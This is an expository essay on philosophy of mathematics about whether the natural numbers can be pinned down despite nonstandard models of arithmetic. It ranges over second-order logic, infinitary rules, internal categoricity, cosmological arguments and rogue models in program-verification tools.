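Thoralf's doubt is easy to confuse with a puzzle about rules in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their answers so far fit addition, but they also fit a function that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who meant this function by "plus" would answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. The puzzle is what makes it the case that the person meant addition all along, rather than this function.

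That answer is wrong, and anyone can check it. A person who used PA but whose words referred to one of its nonstandard models would answer "125", because PA proves every correct sum of ordinary numbers. Button and Smith add that we can restrict the doubt to models of true arithmetic. The person would then agree with us about every sentence in the language of arithmetic. The engineer could catch Kripke's speaker with a well-chosen sum, but could not detect this person with any sum or proof.

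A solution to Kripke's puzzle would therefore not resolve Thoralf's doubt. Even if something settled how a speaker would answer every possible sum, the answers would be the same whichever model the speaker's words referred to. But computational structuralists do need the puzzle to have a solution, because they assume that a child has learned to add, and not merely to do something that has agreed with addition so far. Horsten acknowledges that this is an assumption, that the child can never give conclusive evidence for it, and that the whole mathematical community is in the same position.

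### A finite model with contradictions

The argument assumes classical logic, which Nuno Maia identified as another gap. In Graham Priest's logic LP, a sentence can be both true and false, and PA has finite models.

To build one, take the natural numbers and merge all those from 10 onwards into a single element, which keeps every property that any of them had. Both 15 and 16 are now the merged element, so "7 + 8 = 16" is true. It is also false, because 15 and 16 were different numbers before the merger. Priest proved that true sentences stay true after merging, although they may become false as well. Every axiom of PA is therefore true in this structure. The structure has only eleven elements, so a program can compute addition by looking it up in an eleven-by-eleven table. It is therefore a model of PA with computable addition, but it is not the standard model.

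This structure is easy to tell apart from the natural numbers because "7 + 8 = 16" is true in it. But the merger can begin at any number, however large. If it began beyond every number that will ever turn up in a calculation, no sum that anyone actually does would reveal the difference. Adding the axiom that no sum has two different values would not rule the structure out, because that axiom is both true and false in it.

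The natural remedy is to require that no sentence be both true and false in an intended model. Most mathematicians would readily accept this requirement, but Nuno Maia argues that the argument's supporters had not stated it and that it does not follow from our ability to compute.

### Finiteness as a basic notion

Carrara and colleagues think that Horsten's account starts in the wrong place, with the axioms of PA and a method for adding. The axioms are formulas, which are finite strings of symbols, and the method works on numerals, which are also finite strings. Anyone who understands either must already know what a finite string is. If we know that, we can describe the standard model without mentioning addition, as the model in which every number has finitely many predecessors.

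Carrara and colleagues illustrate this with the definition of a row of strokes. A single stroke is a row, and adding a stroke to a row gives another row. If we read this as the description of a process, it yields |, ||, ||| and so on, and nothing else. If we read it only as a pair of axioms, it has nonstandard models, just as PA does. To read it as a process, we must already have the idea of a finite number of steps. They conclude that this idea is basic, in that we do not define it in terms of anything simpler and no system of axioms captures it. They allow that we may acquire it by practice, but in that case practice in counting is enough, and addition has no special role.

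Nuno Maia defends Horsten against part of this criticism. A child can use a method of addition correctly without understanding what a method is, so on Horsten's account the child does not need the concept of finiteness. This is right about the child, but it does not help someone who wants to know which structure the child's words refer to, because the answer still contains the word "finite".

It is unclear how much Carrara and colleagues have explained. Putnam complained that appeals to a special faculty for grasping mathematical objects are "unhelpful as epistemology and unpersuasive as science". The faculty they appeal to is at least modest, since it begins with marks we can see. But people have only seen short rows of marks, and Thoralf questions the step from these to the idea of any finite row whatever. Carrara and colleagues say that this idea is basic and don't explain it further.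 Their proposal does have the merit of stating the assumption openly, whereas the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem tends to leave it implicit in the word "computable".

### Can the sceptic state the doubt?

Thoralf's own argument faces a difficulty. To show that PA has nonstandard models, he uses the compactness theorem, which is about finite formulas and proofs. If "finite" has no definite meaning, then neither do "formula" and "proof", and he cannot state the result that worries him. If "finite" does have a definite meaning, we can say which model is standard. Carrara and colleagues raise a similar dilemma. A sceptic who accepts that arithmetic has a definite formal language has already accepted an example of the standard model, namely the numerals of that language, while a sceptic who denies it can no longer say what PA is.

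Button and Smith say the trouble is confusion about where to begin. Thoralf asks us to treat all of mathematics as an uninterpreted foreign language, but then uses one part of it, model theory, as if its meaning were perfectly clear.

Thoralf can avoid the muddle by addressing only people who believe in model theory. He can tell them that, by their own standards, PA has many models, and that they have no plausible account of how they refer to one rather than another. Button and Smith accept that this challenge makes sense. But they suspect that Thoralf expects every such account to fail because numbers, unlike planets and dinosaurs, have no effect on us. That would be a problem about how we refer to any abstract object, and it would remain even if all models of PA were isomorphic.

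Some sceptics argue differently from Thoralf. Gaifman considers the logician Abraham Robinson's scepticism coherent, although it lacks a detailed philosophical account.

Button and Smith expect any other theorem of model theory to help as little against the doubt as Tennenbaum's does. To state such a theorem, we need a theory richer than PA, in which we can talk about arbitrary finite numbers. Thoralf can then ask how we fix the intended model of that theory.

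## Second-order logic, infinite rules and physical time

The engineer could not rule out extra steps because first-order logic has no sentence for "and there are no other steps". Second-order logic does have one. Its quantifiers can range over sets of objects as well as over the objects themselves, so a single axiom can replace PA's induction schema:

∀X([X(0) ∧ ∀y(X(y) → X(S(y)))] → ∀y X(y))

Here X stands for any set of elements, and X(y) means that y belongs to X. If a set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, it contains every element.

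### Dedekind's theorem

Call the resulting theory PA₂. Dedekind proved in 1888 that all its models are isomorphic.

Let M be any model, and let X be the set of its standard elements, those named by 0, S0, SS0 and so on. X contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the new axiom it contains every element of M. Pairing each natural number n with the element n steps after M's zero therefore leaves no element out. No two numbers share an element. If 3 and 5 did, then SSS0 would equal SSSSS0, and cancelling three successors by axiom 2 would give 0 = SS0, which contradicts axiom 1. The pairing matches zero with zero and successors with successors. It also preserves sums and products, because axioms 3 to 6 determine x + 0, x + 1, x + 2 and so on one at a time, and then x · 0, x · 1, x · 2 and so on. M is therefore isomorphic to the natural numbers.

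The proof works because the axiom covers the set of standard elements, which no formula of first-order PA defines in a nonstandard model.

All models of PA₂ are isomorphic, so each sentence has the same truth value in all of them. Every truth of arithmetic therefore holds in every model of PA₂, including the statement that the machine searching for a contradiction in PA runs forever.

### What the word "all" costs

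No proof system can derive all these consequences. PA₂ has finitely many axioms, so we can join them into one sentence, D. Let φ be the claim that a certain machine stops. If the machine stops, "if D, then φ" is true in every structure. If it doesn't, "if D, then not φ" is. If a system whose proofs a program can check proved exactly the second-order sentences that are true in every structure, a program could solve the halting problem by searching for a proof of either conditional. No program can solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) gives a stronger result, that even in the language of second-order arithmetic no formula defines the set of codes of the sentences true in every structure.

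Second-order logic also depends heavily on facts about sets. The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Yet there is a second-order sentence, with no basic symbols, that has a model if and only if the hypothesis is true. W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, found it very difficult to see any real difference between the two as foundations for mathematics.

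Gaifman objects to basing the natural numbers on the idea of all subsets of an infinite set, because that idea is the less secure of the two. Following the mathematician Edward Nelson, Gaifman compares this to vouching for someone's honesty by calling a much less honest witness. The objection has force, although Dedekind's proof uses only one of these subsets, the set of standard elements. Weaker logics, discussed below, are meant to provide that set without assuming all the others.

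### Some sets instead of all

In 1950 Henkin reinterpreted the quantifiers over sets so that proof and truth matched again. In a Henkin model, X ranges over some collection of sets of elements, which may leave out many sets. The collection must contain every set that a formula of the language defines, a requirement known as comprehension. (Henkin models treat relations and functions the same way, and the usual definition adds a form of the axiom of choice.) A sentence is provable by the standard rules of second-order logic exactly when it is true in all Henkin models. A model is full if its collection contains every set of elements.

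Compactness holds again under this semantics, so there are nonstandard models again. The construction with the new name c, applied to PA₂, gives a Henkin model with an element greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on. The induction axiom holds in that model for every set in the collection, but the set of standard elements isn't in the collection.

An axiom requiring that no set be missing would have to be true in exactly the full models, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no second-order sentence is. For example, "for every X there is a Y with the same members" is true in every Henkin model, because X and Y range over the same collection.

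Two people can therefore write the same axioms and accept the same proofs while one means all sets and the other only some. Button's *Mathematical internal realism* (2018) asks how the first could have learned the fuller meaning. A teacher could explain "all subsets" by presenting a theory of sets, but that theory also has unintended interpretations, so the pupil must already understand it in the intended way. Explaining the intended interpretation would take a third theory, and so on without end. Picollo and Waxman's *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* (2023) makes a similar point about models, which is again Putnam's "just more theory" move. Two models of first-order set theory can have non-isomorphic natural numbers, yet each model's natural numbers satisfy, within that model, the definition of a full model of PA₂.

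Gaifman suggests keeping the first-order schema but treating it as a standing commitment, so that induction applies to any precise predicate in any language, including languages not yet invented. Vague predicates such as "small" have to be excluded, because zero is small and adding one to a small number seems to give a small number, yet not every number is small. If someone introduced a predicate true of exactly the standard elements, induction would rule out any others. Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, report the usual criticism that this commitment amounts to a fragment of second-order logic and can hardly do better than full second-order logic. The commitment also has no effect on a nonstandard model until someone has such a predicate, and the sceptic asks how anyone comes to have one.

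### A rule with infinitely many premises

Another proposal leaves the language alone and strengthens the rules of proof. The ω-rule, which David Hilbert introduced, allows this step:

From φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … infer ∀x φ(x).

Since PA proves of each ordinary step that the searching machine is still running, the ω-rule lets us conclude that it never stops.

Adding the ω-rule to PA settles every sentence of arithmetic. PA already proves all the true sentences without quantifiers. A true "there exists" sentence follows from one of its true instances, and by the ω-rule a true "for all" sentence follows from all of its instances. Working up from simple sentences to complicated ones, we can prove every true sentence of arithmetic. In *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, Warren and Waxman (2019) note that the same holds if we start from the much weaker Robinson arithmetic.

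The ω-rule settles every sentence of arithmetic, but true arithmetic still has nonstandard models, so the rule does not yet fix the structure. To exclude those models, we must also apply the rule to formulas containing names added later. Suppose someone introduces c as the name of a nonstandard number. Then c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, … are all true, so the ω-rule yields ∀x c ≠ x, and therefore c ≠ c, which is a contradiction. So anyone who accepts the rule for every possible name cannot consistently believe that a nonstandard number exists.

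Nobody can write out the infinitely many premises that the rule requires. Rudolf Carnap thought in 1934 that there was "nothing to prevent the practical application of such a rule", but it is unclear what he had in mind. Warren and Waxman argue that people cannot follow the rule. If human thought is the mechanical operation of a brain, then by Church's thesis a Turing machine could simulate it, and no Turing machine can list the truths of arithmetic. Someone can accept a single instance of the rule for another reason, such as a general argument that covers all the premises at once, but then their acceptance rests on that argument and not on the rule.

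Perhaps a machine could check the premises. If it took one minute for the first check, half a minute for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, it would finish infinitely many checks in two minutes. Philosophers call this a supertask, and some solutions of the equations of general relativity appear to permit something like it. The machine could test Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, on each even number in turn. If it found no counterexample, would that show that the conjecture has a definite truth value?

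Warren and Waxman (2019) answer that it would not. The run establishes that 4 is the sum of two primes, that 6 is, and so on, but PA already proves each such claim that is true. Getting from these individual claims to one about every even number takes the ω-rule or an equally strong form of induction, and either of those would settle the matter without the computer. We could use the machine to find out whether the conjecture is true, but we would still lack an explanation of what makes "every number" mean every standard number and nothing else.

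### Building "finitely many" into the logic

Dedekind's proof needs only the set of standard elements, so we might add just enough to first-order logic to describe that set. One way is to add a quantifier for "there are only finitely many". PA together with the axiom "for every x, there are only finitely many y below x" has no nonstandard models, because a nonstandard element has all of 0, 1, 2 and so on below it.

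Computer scientists often prefer an operator for transitive closure. Applied to a relation, it gives a new relation that holds between x and y when a finite chain of links in the original relation leads from x to y. The engineer can then write the missing clause, "every step is either step 0 or reachable from step 0 by taking successors". Both this operator and the "finitely many" quantifier are much weaker than full second-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that whether a sentence with the "finitely many" quantifier is true in a given structure does not vary between set-theoretic universes (transitive models of set theory), even when the continuum hypothesis is true in one and false in another.

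Neither addition, however, has a complete proof system. If one did, a program could use it to list all the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible. The underlying reason is that compactness fails in any logic that fixes the natural numbers. Each finite part of the list of axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on is compatible with the theory, but the whole list is not. Button notes that any logic with a sound and complete system of finite proofs is compact. So no logic with such a system can fix the natural numbers.

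Per Lindström proved in 1969 that the trouble starts as soon as we go beyond first-order logic at all. No logic with more expressive power than first-order logic has both the compactness property and the Löwenheim–Skolem property for countable models. (The theorem assumes a few basic features, such as that every sentence has a negation and that isomorphic structures make the same sentences true.) Logics differ in which property they give up:

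| Logic | Can fix the natural numbers | Compact | Löwenheim–Skolem | Complete finite proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second-order, Henkin models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-order with "uncountably many" | No | Yes, for countable theories | No | Yes |
| First-order with "finitely many" or transitive closure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second-order, full models | Yes | No | No | No |

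Second-order logic with Henkin models is no exception to Lindström's theorem, because it is really first-order logic with two or more kinds of variable. The quantifier "there are uncountably many" adds expressive power and still has a complete proof system, but it doesn't help the engineer, because the argument with c still applies.

An engineer may reasonably give up completeness to get a specification with the intended meaning, at least for readers who already understand "finite". A proof system for transitive closure can be sound and still prove a great deal. It will miss some true claims about what a device does, but so will PA.

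### Categoricity proved from inside

Button wanted a position that avoids both the regress about semantics and the limits of proof. Explaining the concept of number through models requires a semantics that we cannot explain, and explaining it through proofs leaves out some truths of arithmetic, because no system whose proofs a program can check yields them all. The philosopher Michael Dummett concluded that no formal system fully expresses the concept. Button resists this because it would mean that either we are not machines or we lack the concept of number, and a philosophy of mathematics should not have to rule out that we are machines.

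The alternative comes from work with Sean Walsh. It does without models and asks what second-order logic can prove about its own number structures. Imagine two people, Solange and Tristan, who each accept the second-order axioms in their own vocabulary. She calls certain things numbers₁ and he calls certain things numbers₂, and each has a successor function. The following is a theorem of second-order logic, provable by the ordinary rules:

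If numbers₁ and numbers₂ both satisfy the axioms, then some relation R pairs them off one-to-one and preserves successor.

To prove it, consider every relation that links the two zeros and, whenever it links two things, also links their successors. Let R hold between x and y if all of these relations link x and y. Comprehension guarantees that R exists. Solange's induction axiom then implies that each of her numbers has exactly one partner under R, and Tristan's implies the same for his. Logicians call this result internal categoricity. Unlike Dedekind's theorem, it is not about models and needs no background set theory.

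For each arithmetical sentence φ, it is also a theorem that either φ holds of everything that satisfies the axioms or its negation does. Suppose Solange asserts Goldbach's conjecture and Tristan denies it. If they share a logical language, they cannot settle the dispute by saying that the conjecture holds for her numbers but not for his, so one of them is wrong. Button takes this to show that every arithmetical claim has a determinate truth value, even though the axioms leave many claims unproved.

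Since the theorem is provable, it is true in every Henkin model, including those with nonstandard elements. In such a model, Solange's numbers and Tristan's can both be nonstandard, but they have to match. Hers cannot be standard while his are nonstandard, because his elements that correspond to her numbers would then form a set in the collection, and his induction axiom would fail for that set. So the theorem guarantees that the two number systems match, but not that either consists only of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

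Picollo and Waxman accept that Button and Walsh have shown, in a sense, that arithmetic concerns a unique structure, but deny that this settles every truth about it. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence R, second-order logic still proves "R is true of all number structures or R is false of all number structures", but neither half of it. If arithmetical words get their meaning only from our axioms and proofs, as Button's approach assumes, then nothing explains why R is determinately true or why it is determinately false.

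Vagueness is a parallel case. On some theories, it is determinately true that baldness ends at exactly one number of hairs, but no particular number is determinately the one.

Picollo and Waxman also note that the second theorem is an infinite collection of theorems, one for each φ. This lets the internalist assert of any given sentence that it is determinate, but not that all sentences are. PA can likewise confirm its own consistency only number by number. Button and Walsh try to state the general claim inside the theory as a claim about what is provable. Picollo and Waxman reply that the individual cases do not follow from this claim, because the theory cannot prove in general that whatever is provable is true.

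Their main criticism seems right if the aim is to fix the truth value of every claim that a machine stops. Consider a machine that searches for a contradiction in second-order arithmetic. It runs forever, but by the second incompleteness theorem the axioms and standard rules do not prove this. The machine therefore stops in some Henkin models and not in others, even though internal categoricity holds in all of them. Internal categoricity is more useful when two parties want to be sure they mean the same thing. Two engineers who each accept only first-order PA could consistently disagree about whether this machine stops. If they combine their vocabularies in one second-order language and accept induction for it, they can no longer both be right, though the second-order axioms do not prove which of them is.

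### Which logic should an AI reason in?

Yudkowsky, who writes about the design of safe AI, raised the issue in a series of dialogues published in 2012 and 2013. In *Second-Order Logic*, one speaker is unmoved by mathematicians' doubts about sets and asks how the choice of logic would affect what an AI does in the physical world. This speaker expects a physical machine to run through standard times only. If a computer searches for a contradiction in PA, nobody will ever see it stop, because it could stop only at a nonstandard time. This prediction follows from second-order arithmetic but not from first-order PA.

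The other speaker replies that a first-order theory can give the same prediction, since ZF proves that PA is consistent. But if the machine searched for a contradiction in ZF instead, we would also expect it to run forever, and we would need a still stronger theory to prove it. The first speaker suspects that people who keep moving to stronger theories are secretly relying on the belief that all times are standard.

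Perhaps time is finite and the universe will run down before any very long computation ends. A first-order theory can describe a bounded stretch of time completely. The first speaker would not want to build an AI that assumed time is finite, in case that was wrong.

The best argument on the other side is that an AI that works by manipulating symbols gains no new access to the intended model from being told that its logic is second-order. Second-order arithmetic can be written as a first-order theory with two kinds of variable, lower-case letters for numbers and capital letters for collections of numbers, together with a symbol for membership and axioms stating that the collections one can describe exist. This many-sorted theory has exactly the same proofs as second-order arithmetic under its standard rules, but it also has models in which many collections are missing, as in Henkin's semantics.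 A program that derives sentences by these rules will therefore derive the same ones whether its designer takes the capital letters to range over all collections or only over some.

Second-order arithmetic proves more than PA, including PA's consistency. The speaker who defends first-order logic attributes this to second-order arithmetic's axioms about collections. ZF has more such axioms and proves still more, including the consistency of second-order arithmetic.

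The first speaker also argues that an AI that thought only in first-order logic would see PA's induction axioms as infinitely many separate facts about time, each needing its own evidence. A single second-order axiom is a far simpler hypothesis, and it explains why all the first-order ones hold. This is a good reason to let an AI quantify over properties, but not to prefer the full semantics, because the many-sorted theory also has induction as a single axiom. The two-sorted first-order theory ACA₀ even has only finitely many axioms, and it proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as PA.

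The prediction about the machine is also a weaker test than it appears. An AI that reasoned in PA would correctly predict that the machine is still running at any step anyone could name and check. It would fail only if asked whether the machine will ever stop, for instance by someone deciding whether to keep paying for its electricity. To answer that, the AI needs another true axiom, such as the consistency of PA, which it can use equally well in first-order or second-order logic.

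### Finiteness from cosmology

The first speaker in the dialogue assumes that physical time is standard and wants a logic that can express this. The philosopher Hartry Field had earlier reasoned in the opposite direction, from physical time to the meaning of "finite". His argument rests on two assumptions about the universe. It uses sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member and in which any two events are at least one second apart.

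1. Time is infinite, in the sense that there is no finite limit on how many events such a set can contain.
2. Time is Archimedean, meaning that every such set contains only finitely many events.

If both are true, there are finitely many things of some kind exactly when we can pair each of them with a different event in one of these sets. Suppose someone interprets "finitely many" so that a nonstandard number has only finitely many predecessors. Then there would have to be infinitely many events, a second or more apart, between some first event and some last one. The second assumption rules this out, provided that "event", "earlier" and "one second" have their ordinary meanings. If they do, "finitely many" must have its standard meaning too, and the axiom that every number has finitely many predecessors then excludes the nonstandard models.

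Both assumptions are necessary. If time lasted only 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, a set with 10¹⁰¹ members would have no matching set of events and would count as infinite. If time were not Archimedean, two moments could have infinitely many seconds between them, and some infinite sets would count as finite.

In *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, the logician Torkel Franzén (1998) argues that even if we grant that it is quite definite what an event is, it does not follow that "finitely many events" is any more definite than "finitely many numbers". The second assumption contains the word "finitely", so someone who thinks that word has no definite meaning will think the same of the assumption.

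Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, conceded that the argument would not convince such a person. He meant it for people who are strongly inclined to think that "finite" is determinate but are puzzled about how it could be, given that everything we accept about it has nonstandard models. Horsten, in defending the argument from computation, also gave up on persuading the sceptic. Field's version has the advantage that he identifies something outside our theories, the actual course of events, that could make "finite" determinate.

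Charles Parsons, another philosopher of mathematics, doubted that anyone could accept the assumption about time without already having ruled out nonstandard models on mathematical grounds. The claim that time is Archimedean comes from a physical theory that scientists developed together with a lot of mathematics, including the real numbers, rather than from direct observation. This objection seems more serious than Franzén's because it also applies to the people Field was addressing. Field could answer that the structure of time fixes what our words mean whether or not we know that structure. But he was uneasy about using physics this way and defended it partly by elimination: "I don't know any other way to secure determinacy."

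The proposal also makes arithmetic depend on cosmology. Field accepts that if the assumptions about time are false, we will have to accept that "finite" is radically indeterminate. Field added in a further message that a general claim about all numbers might then fail to be determinately true even though all its ordinary instances are true. "The machine never stops" could be such a claim.

Gaifman takes the opposite view of the same possibility. It is conceivable, though extremely unlikely, that physicists will discover infinitesimal magnitudes, and with them a physical structure that contains a nonstandard model of arithmetic. Even then, according to Gaifman, nobody would have found another meaning for "natural number".

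## Unintended models in program verification

People who prove programs correct regularly encounter unintended models, although their theories are usually much weaker than PA. A tool may fail to prove a true claim about a list or a network protocol because the claim is false in an unintended model where the list is infinite or the protocol has an infinite series of earlier rounds.

### Runs with extra steps

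In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for proving claims about programs. Its basic sentence is the triple {P} S {Q}, which means that if the program S starts in a state where P is true, and if it stops, then Q is true when it stops. For example, this triple is true when x is an integer:

{x ≤ 0} while x < 0 do x := x + 1 {x = 0}

The program adds 1 to x while x is negative. To prove a triple about a loop, we look for an invariant, a condition that each round of the loop preserves. If the invariant is true at the start, Hoare's loop rule lets us conclude that when the loop stops, the invariant is true and the loop condition is false. Here the invariant is x ≤ 0, because adding 1 to a negative integer never gives a positive one. When the loop stops, x ≤ 0 is true and x < 0 is false, so x = 0.

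In *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics*, Cousot (2026) argues that more than one kind of run fits rules like these, so they do not define what a programming language means, although computer scientists often say they do. The steps of an ordinary run are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether or not the run ends. Cousot also considers runs whose steps are ordered like the natural numbers followed by one or more copies of the integers. In such a run, the loop "while true do x := x + 1" can take x through 0, 1, 2, … and then through …, −2′, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, ….

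Each state in this run follows correctly from the one before. But nothing connects the two parts, since the first has no last step and the second has no first step. In an example from one of Cousot's reviewers, a variable that the loop never changes is 0 throughout the first part and has a different value throughout the second. (This order is simpler than that of a nonstandard model of PA, which has infinitely many copies of the integers.)

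A run can also stop without having a first step. The program in the triple above could have the run …, −3, −2, −1, 0. The invariant x ≤ 0 is true at every step, just as in an ordinary run that starts at −5. Cousot proves that the same triples are true whether or not we allow these extra runs. A triple concerns only runs that stop. From any step in the last part of such a run, only finitely many steps remain, so the remainder is an ordinary run.

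Cousot's definition has to ignore any earlier parts of the run. If a triple could apply from a step in an earlier part, a variable that the loop never changes might be 0 there and 7 at the end, and the loop rule would be wrong. The theorem therefore shows that the rules do not determine what a run is, but it does not reveal an error in anything people have proved with them.

To exclude the extra runs, Cousot adds two proof obligations for loops. They adapt Donald Knuth's method of proving that a loop stops by adding a counter to it and showing that the counter cannot pass some limit.

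- For runs that continue too long, there must be a way to give each step a count of the rounds completed so far. The count must be a natural number and must rise by one with each round. This is possible in any ordinary run, even an endless one. In a copy of the integers we could go back from any step forever, so the count would have to decrease forever, which natural numbers cannot do.
- For runs without a beginning, there must be a way to give each step a count of the rounds still to come, and one finite limit must cover the whole run. The run …, −3, −2, −1, 0 fails because its counts are …, 3, 2, 1, 0.

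Ordinary runs always meet these obligations (the second applies only to runs that stop). So if the logic is understood to be about ordinary runs, nobody has to check them, and all existing proofs remain valid. Cousot notes that authors usually leave this assumption unstated. Event-B, a method for specifying systems, is an exception.

The remedy works only if "natural number" already has its standard meaning, which Cousot assumes. Cousot also notes that, by compactness, no first-order invariant can separate the ordinary runs from the others.

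### Proof by unfolding definitions

Some verification tools, such as Liquid Haskell for Haskell and Leon for Scala, work on programs that consist mainly of recursive definitions. In such a program, a list is either Nil, the empty list, or Cons(h, t), where the head h is the first element and the tail t is the list of remaining elements. The function insert(x, k) puts the number k into a sorted list x. If x is Nil, the result is the list containing only k. If the head of x is at least k, the function puts k in front of it. Otherwise the head stays first and the function inserts k into the tail.

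To prove that insert(Nil, k) is sorted, the tools unfold definitions. Unfolding "insert" turns insert(Nil, k) into Cons(k, Nil), and unfolding "sorted" shows that a list with one element is sorted. In harder cases the tools unfold more instances and pass the resulting quantifier-free formulas to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether such formulas are consistent with the basic facts about integers, lists and so on. The solver treats "insert" and "sorted" as arbitrary functions constrained only by the unfolded instances.

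In *Complete first-order reasoning for functional programs*, which extends a 2023 paper, Murali, Peña and colleagues (2026) proved that repeated unfolding is as good as any first-order method could be for a large class of claims. The relevant theory combines the axioms for lists, the axioms for the other kinds of data, and the program's definitions. Repeated unfolding eventually proves a claim of the form "for all x, …" if the claim is true in every model of this theory, and never proves it if the claim is false in some model. The theorem's main condition is that the axioms must imply that every recursive call has a smaller argument, in some suitable order. Programmers normally establish this anyway when they prove that a function terminates.

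If no finite number of unfoldings proves the claim, then by compactness all of them together have a model in which the claim is false. This model might violate the definitions in places the unfoldings never reached. The condition on recursive calls lets Murali and colleagues correct the functions there, one value at a time, without disturbing values they have already corrected.

A true claim that unfolding never proves must therefore be false in some nonstandard model of the theory. Murali and colleagues call such a model rogue, to distinguish it from nonstandard models that agree with the standard one. Rogue models arise from adding recursive definitions. The axioms for lists alone, or for integers with addition alone, prove or refute every sentence in their own language, so they have no rogue models.

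Suppose, for example, that a property R is false of Nil, true of a one-element list exactly when the element is 1, and true of a longer list exactly when the first two elements are equal and R is true of the tail. Every finite list with property R begins with 1. But a nonstandard model can contain an endless list of 2s, and R can be true of that list and all its tails. The definition allows this because it relates R's value for each of these lists only to its value for the tail, and the endless list has no one-element tail whose element would have to be 1.

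### The sorted list with a stray element

Murali and colleagues' main example is a search through a sorted list. The function elems(x) gives the set of elements of x, which is the empty set if x is Nil and otherwise the head together with elems(tail(x)). The function mem(x, k) looks for k from the front. It returns True if it finds k, and False if it reaches the end or an element larger than k, since in a sorted list everything after that would be larger too. The claim is that if x is sorted, mem(x, k) is true exactly when k is in elems(x).

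This is true of every finite list, but unfolding cannot prove it, because it is false in the following model. The model contains all the finite lists, on which every function has its usual values. It also contains an endless list (s, i) for each infinite sequence s of integers and each integer i. Putting an element in front of an endless list raises i by one, and taking the tail lowers it by one. Without the index i, the endless list of zeros would be its own tail, which the axioms do not allow.

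For an endless list x, let elems(x) contain the elements of x and also −1, even if −1 does not occur in x. This agrees with the definition of elems, because the tail of an endless list is also endless, so −1 belongs to both elems(x) and elems(tail(x)). Let mem give the result of the search, or False if the search would never end.

Now let x be the endless list of zeros with index 0. The claim is false of x, because x is sorted and −1 is in elems(x), but mem(x, −1) is False. The search stops at the first 0, which is larger than −1.

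Liquid Haskell does not look for inductive proofs, but the user can keep this model from blocking the proof by writing it as a function that calls itself on the tail of the list. The tool then has to prove only that the claim holds for Nil, and that it holds for any other list x if it holds for the tail of x.

The rogue model is no counterexample to this second task. The claim is false of the endless list of zeros, but it is also false of the tail, which is another endless list of zeros with a stray −1. So the conditional "if the claim is true of the tail, it is true of x" is true there. In fact it is true in every model. Suppose that x is sorted and that the claim is true of its tail:

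- If k equals the head of x, then mem(x, k) is True and k is in elems(x).
- If k is larger than the head, the search continues in the tail, where the claim is true by assumption.
- If k is smaller than the head, mem(x, k) is False. Since x is sorted, k is also smaller than the head of the tail, if the tail has one, so mem(tail(x), k) is False. By assumption, k is then not in elems(tail(x)), and therefore not in elems(x).

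Unfolding finds this proof. Finally, the tool extends these two results to all lists by induction, outside the solver. This induction is correct because real lists are finite, so the recursive calls end.

Adding an axiom that every list has a length, and that the length is a non-negative integer, does not rule out endless lists. Murali and colleagues explain that the theory also has models with nonstandard integers, where an endless list can have a nonstandard length.

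Some proofs need several hints. If addition is defined by 0 + m = m and S(n) + m = S(n + m), then n + m = m + n is false in a model consisting of the natural numbers and a copy of the integers, where i′ + 0 = (i + 1)′. The user can rule out this model by first proving n + 0 = n by induction. But the induction step for n + m = m + n still fails in a second model, where 0′ + (−1)′ = (−2)′ and (−1)′ + 0′ = 0′. Proving a second lemma, n + S(m) = S(n + m), rules out that model, and the proof then succeeds. PA excludes both models from the beginning because its schema contains all the induction axioms this proof needs, whereas users of Liquid Haskell have to supply them one at a time.

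### Searching for the counter-model

Murali and colleagues' theorem does not give a user a way to know when to stop waiting. They also show that no algorithm can decide, for every claim in their class, whether it is true in all models. A tool still unfolding after an hour may be about to succeed or may go on forever. Seeing the unintended model in which the claim fails would help, but standard solvers can only display finite counterexamples.

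*An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2024) presents FEST, a tool that finds some infinite counter-models. The paper's simplest example is the Echo Machine, which reads a value in its starting round and echoes it. In any later round, it may echo a value it echoed in an earlier round. The machine should never echo two different values. To prove this, an engineer adds the invariant that every value echoed after the starting round was echoed in some earlier round. If we trace a value back through these earlier rounds, we should always reach the starting round, and therefore the same value.

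The first-order description requires only that the rounds be linearly ordered and that the starting round come first, so it has a model in which infinitely many rounds follow the starting round in an endless descending series. Suppose the machine has echoed the value v₁ in each of these later rounds and nothing in the starting round. The invariant is true because each later round has another before it in which the machine echoed v₁. Now the machine reads a different value, v₀, in the starting round and echoes it. It has echoed two values, so this step does not preserve the safety requirement.

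No real Echo Machine could reach this state. The engineer can exclude it by adding one induction axiom: if any round has echoed a value, there is a first round that echoed it. With this axiom, existing solvers complete the proof.

FEST describes the infinite model with a few symbols. One node stands for the starting round, and a "summary node" stands for all the others, which are numbered 0, −1, −2 and so on. Simple formulas give the rest: round i comes before round j if i < j, the earlier round that justifies the echo in round i is i − 1, and every round in the summary node has echoed v₁. To check a sentence in this structure, the tool translates it into a sentence about the integers with addition and order. Presburger's work on addition shows that an algorithm can decide every such sentence. To find a structure, the tool fixes a set of permitted formulas and uses a single query to search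 all the structures that they can describe.

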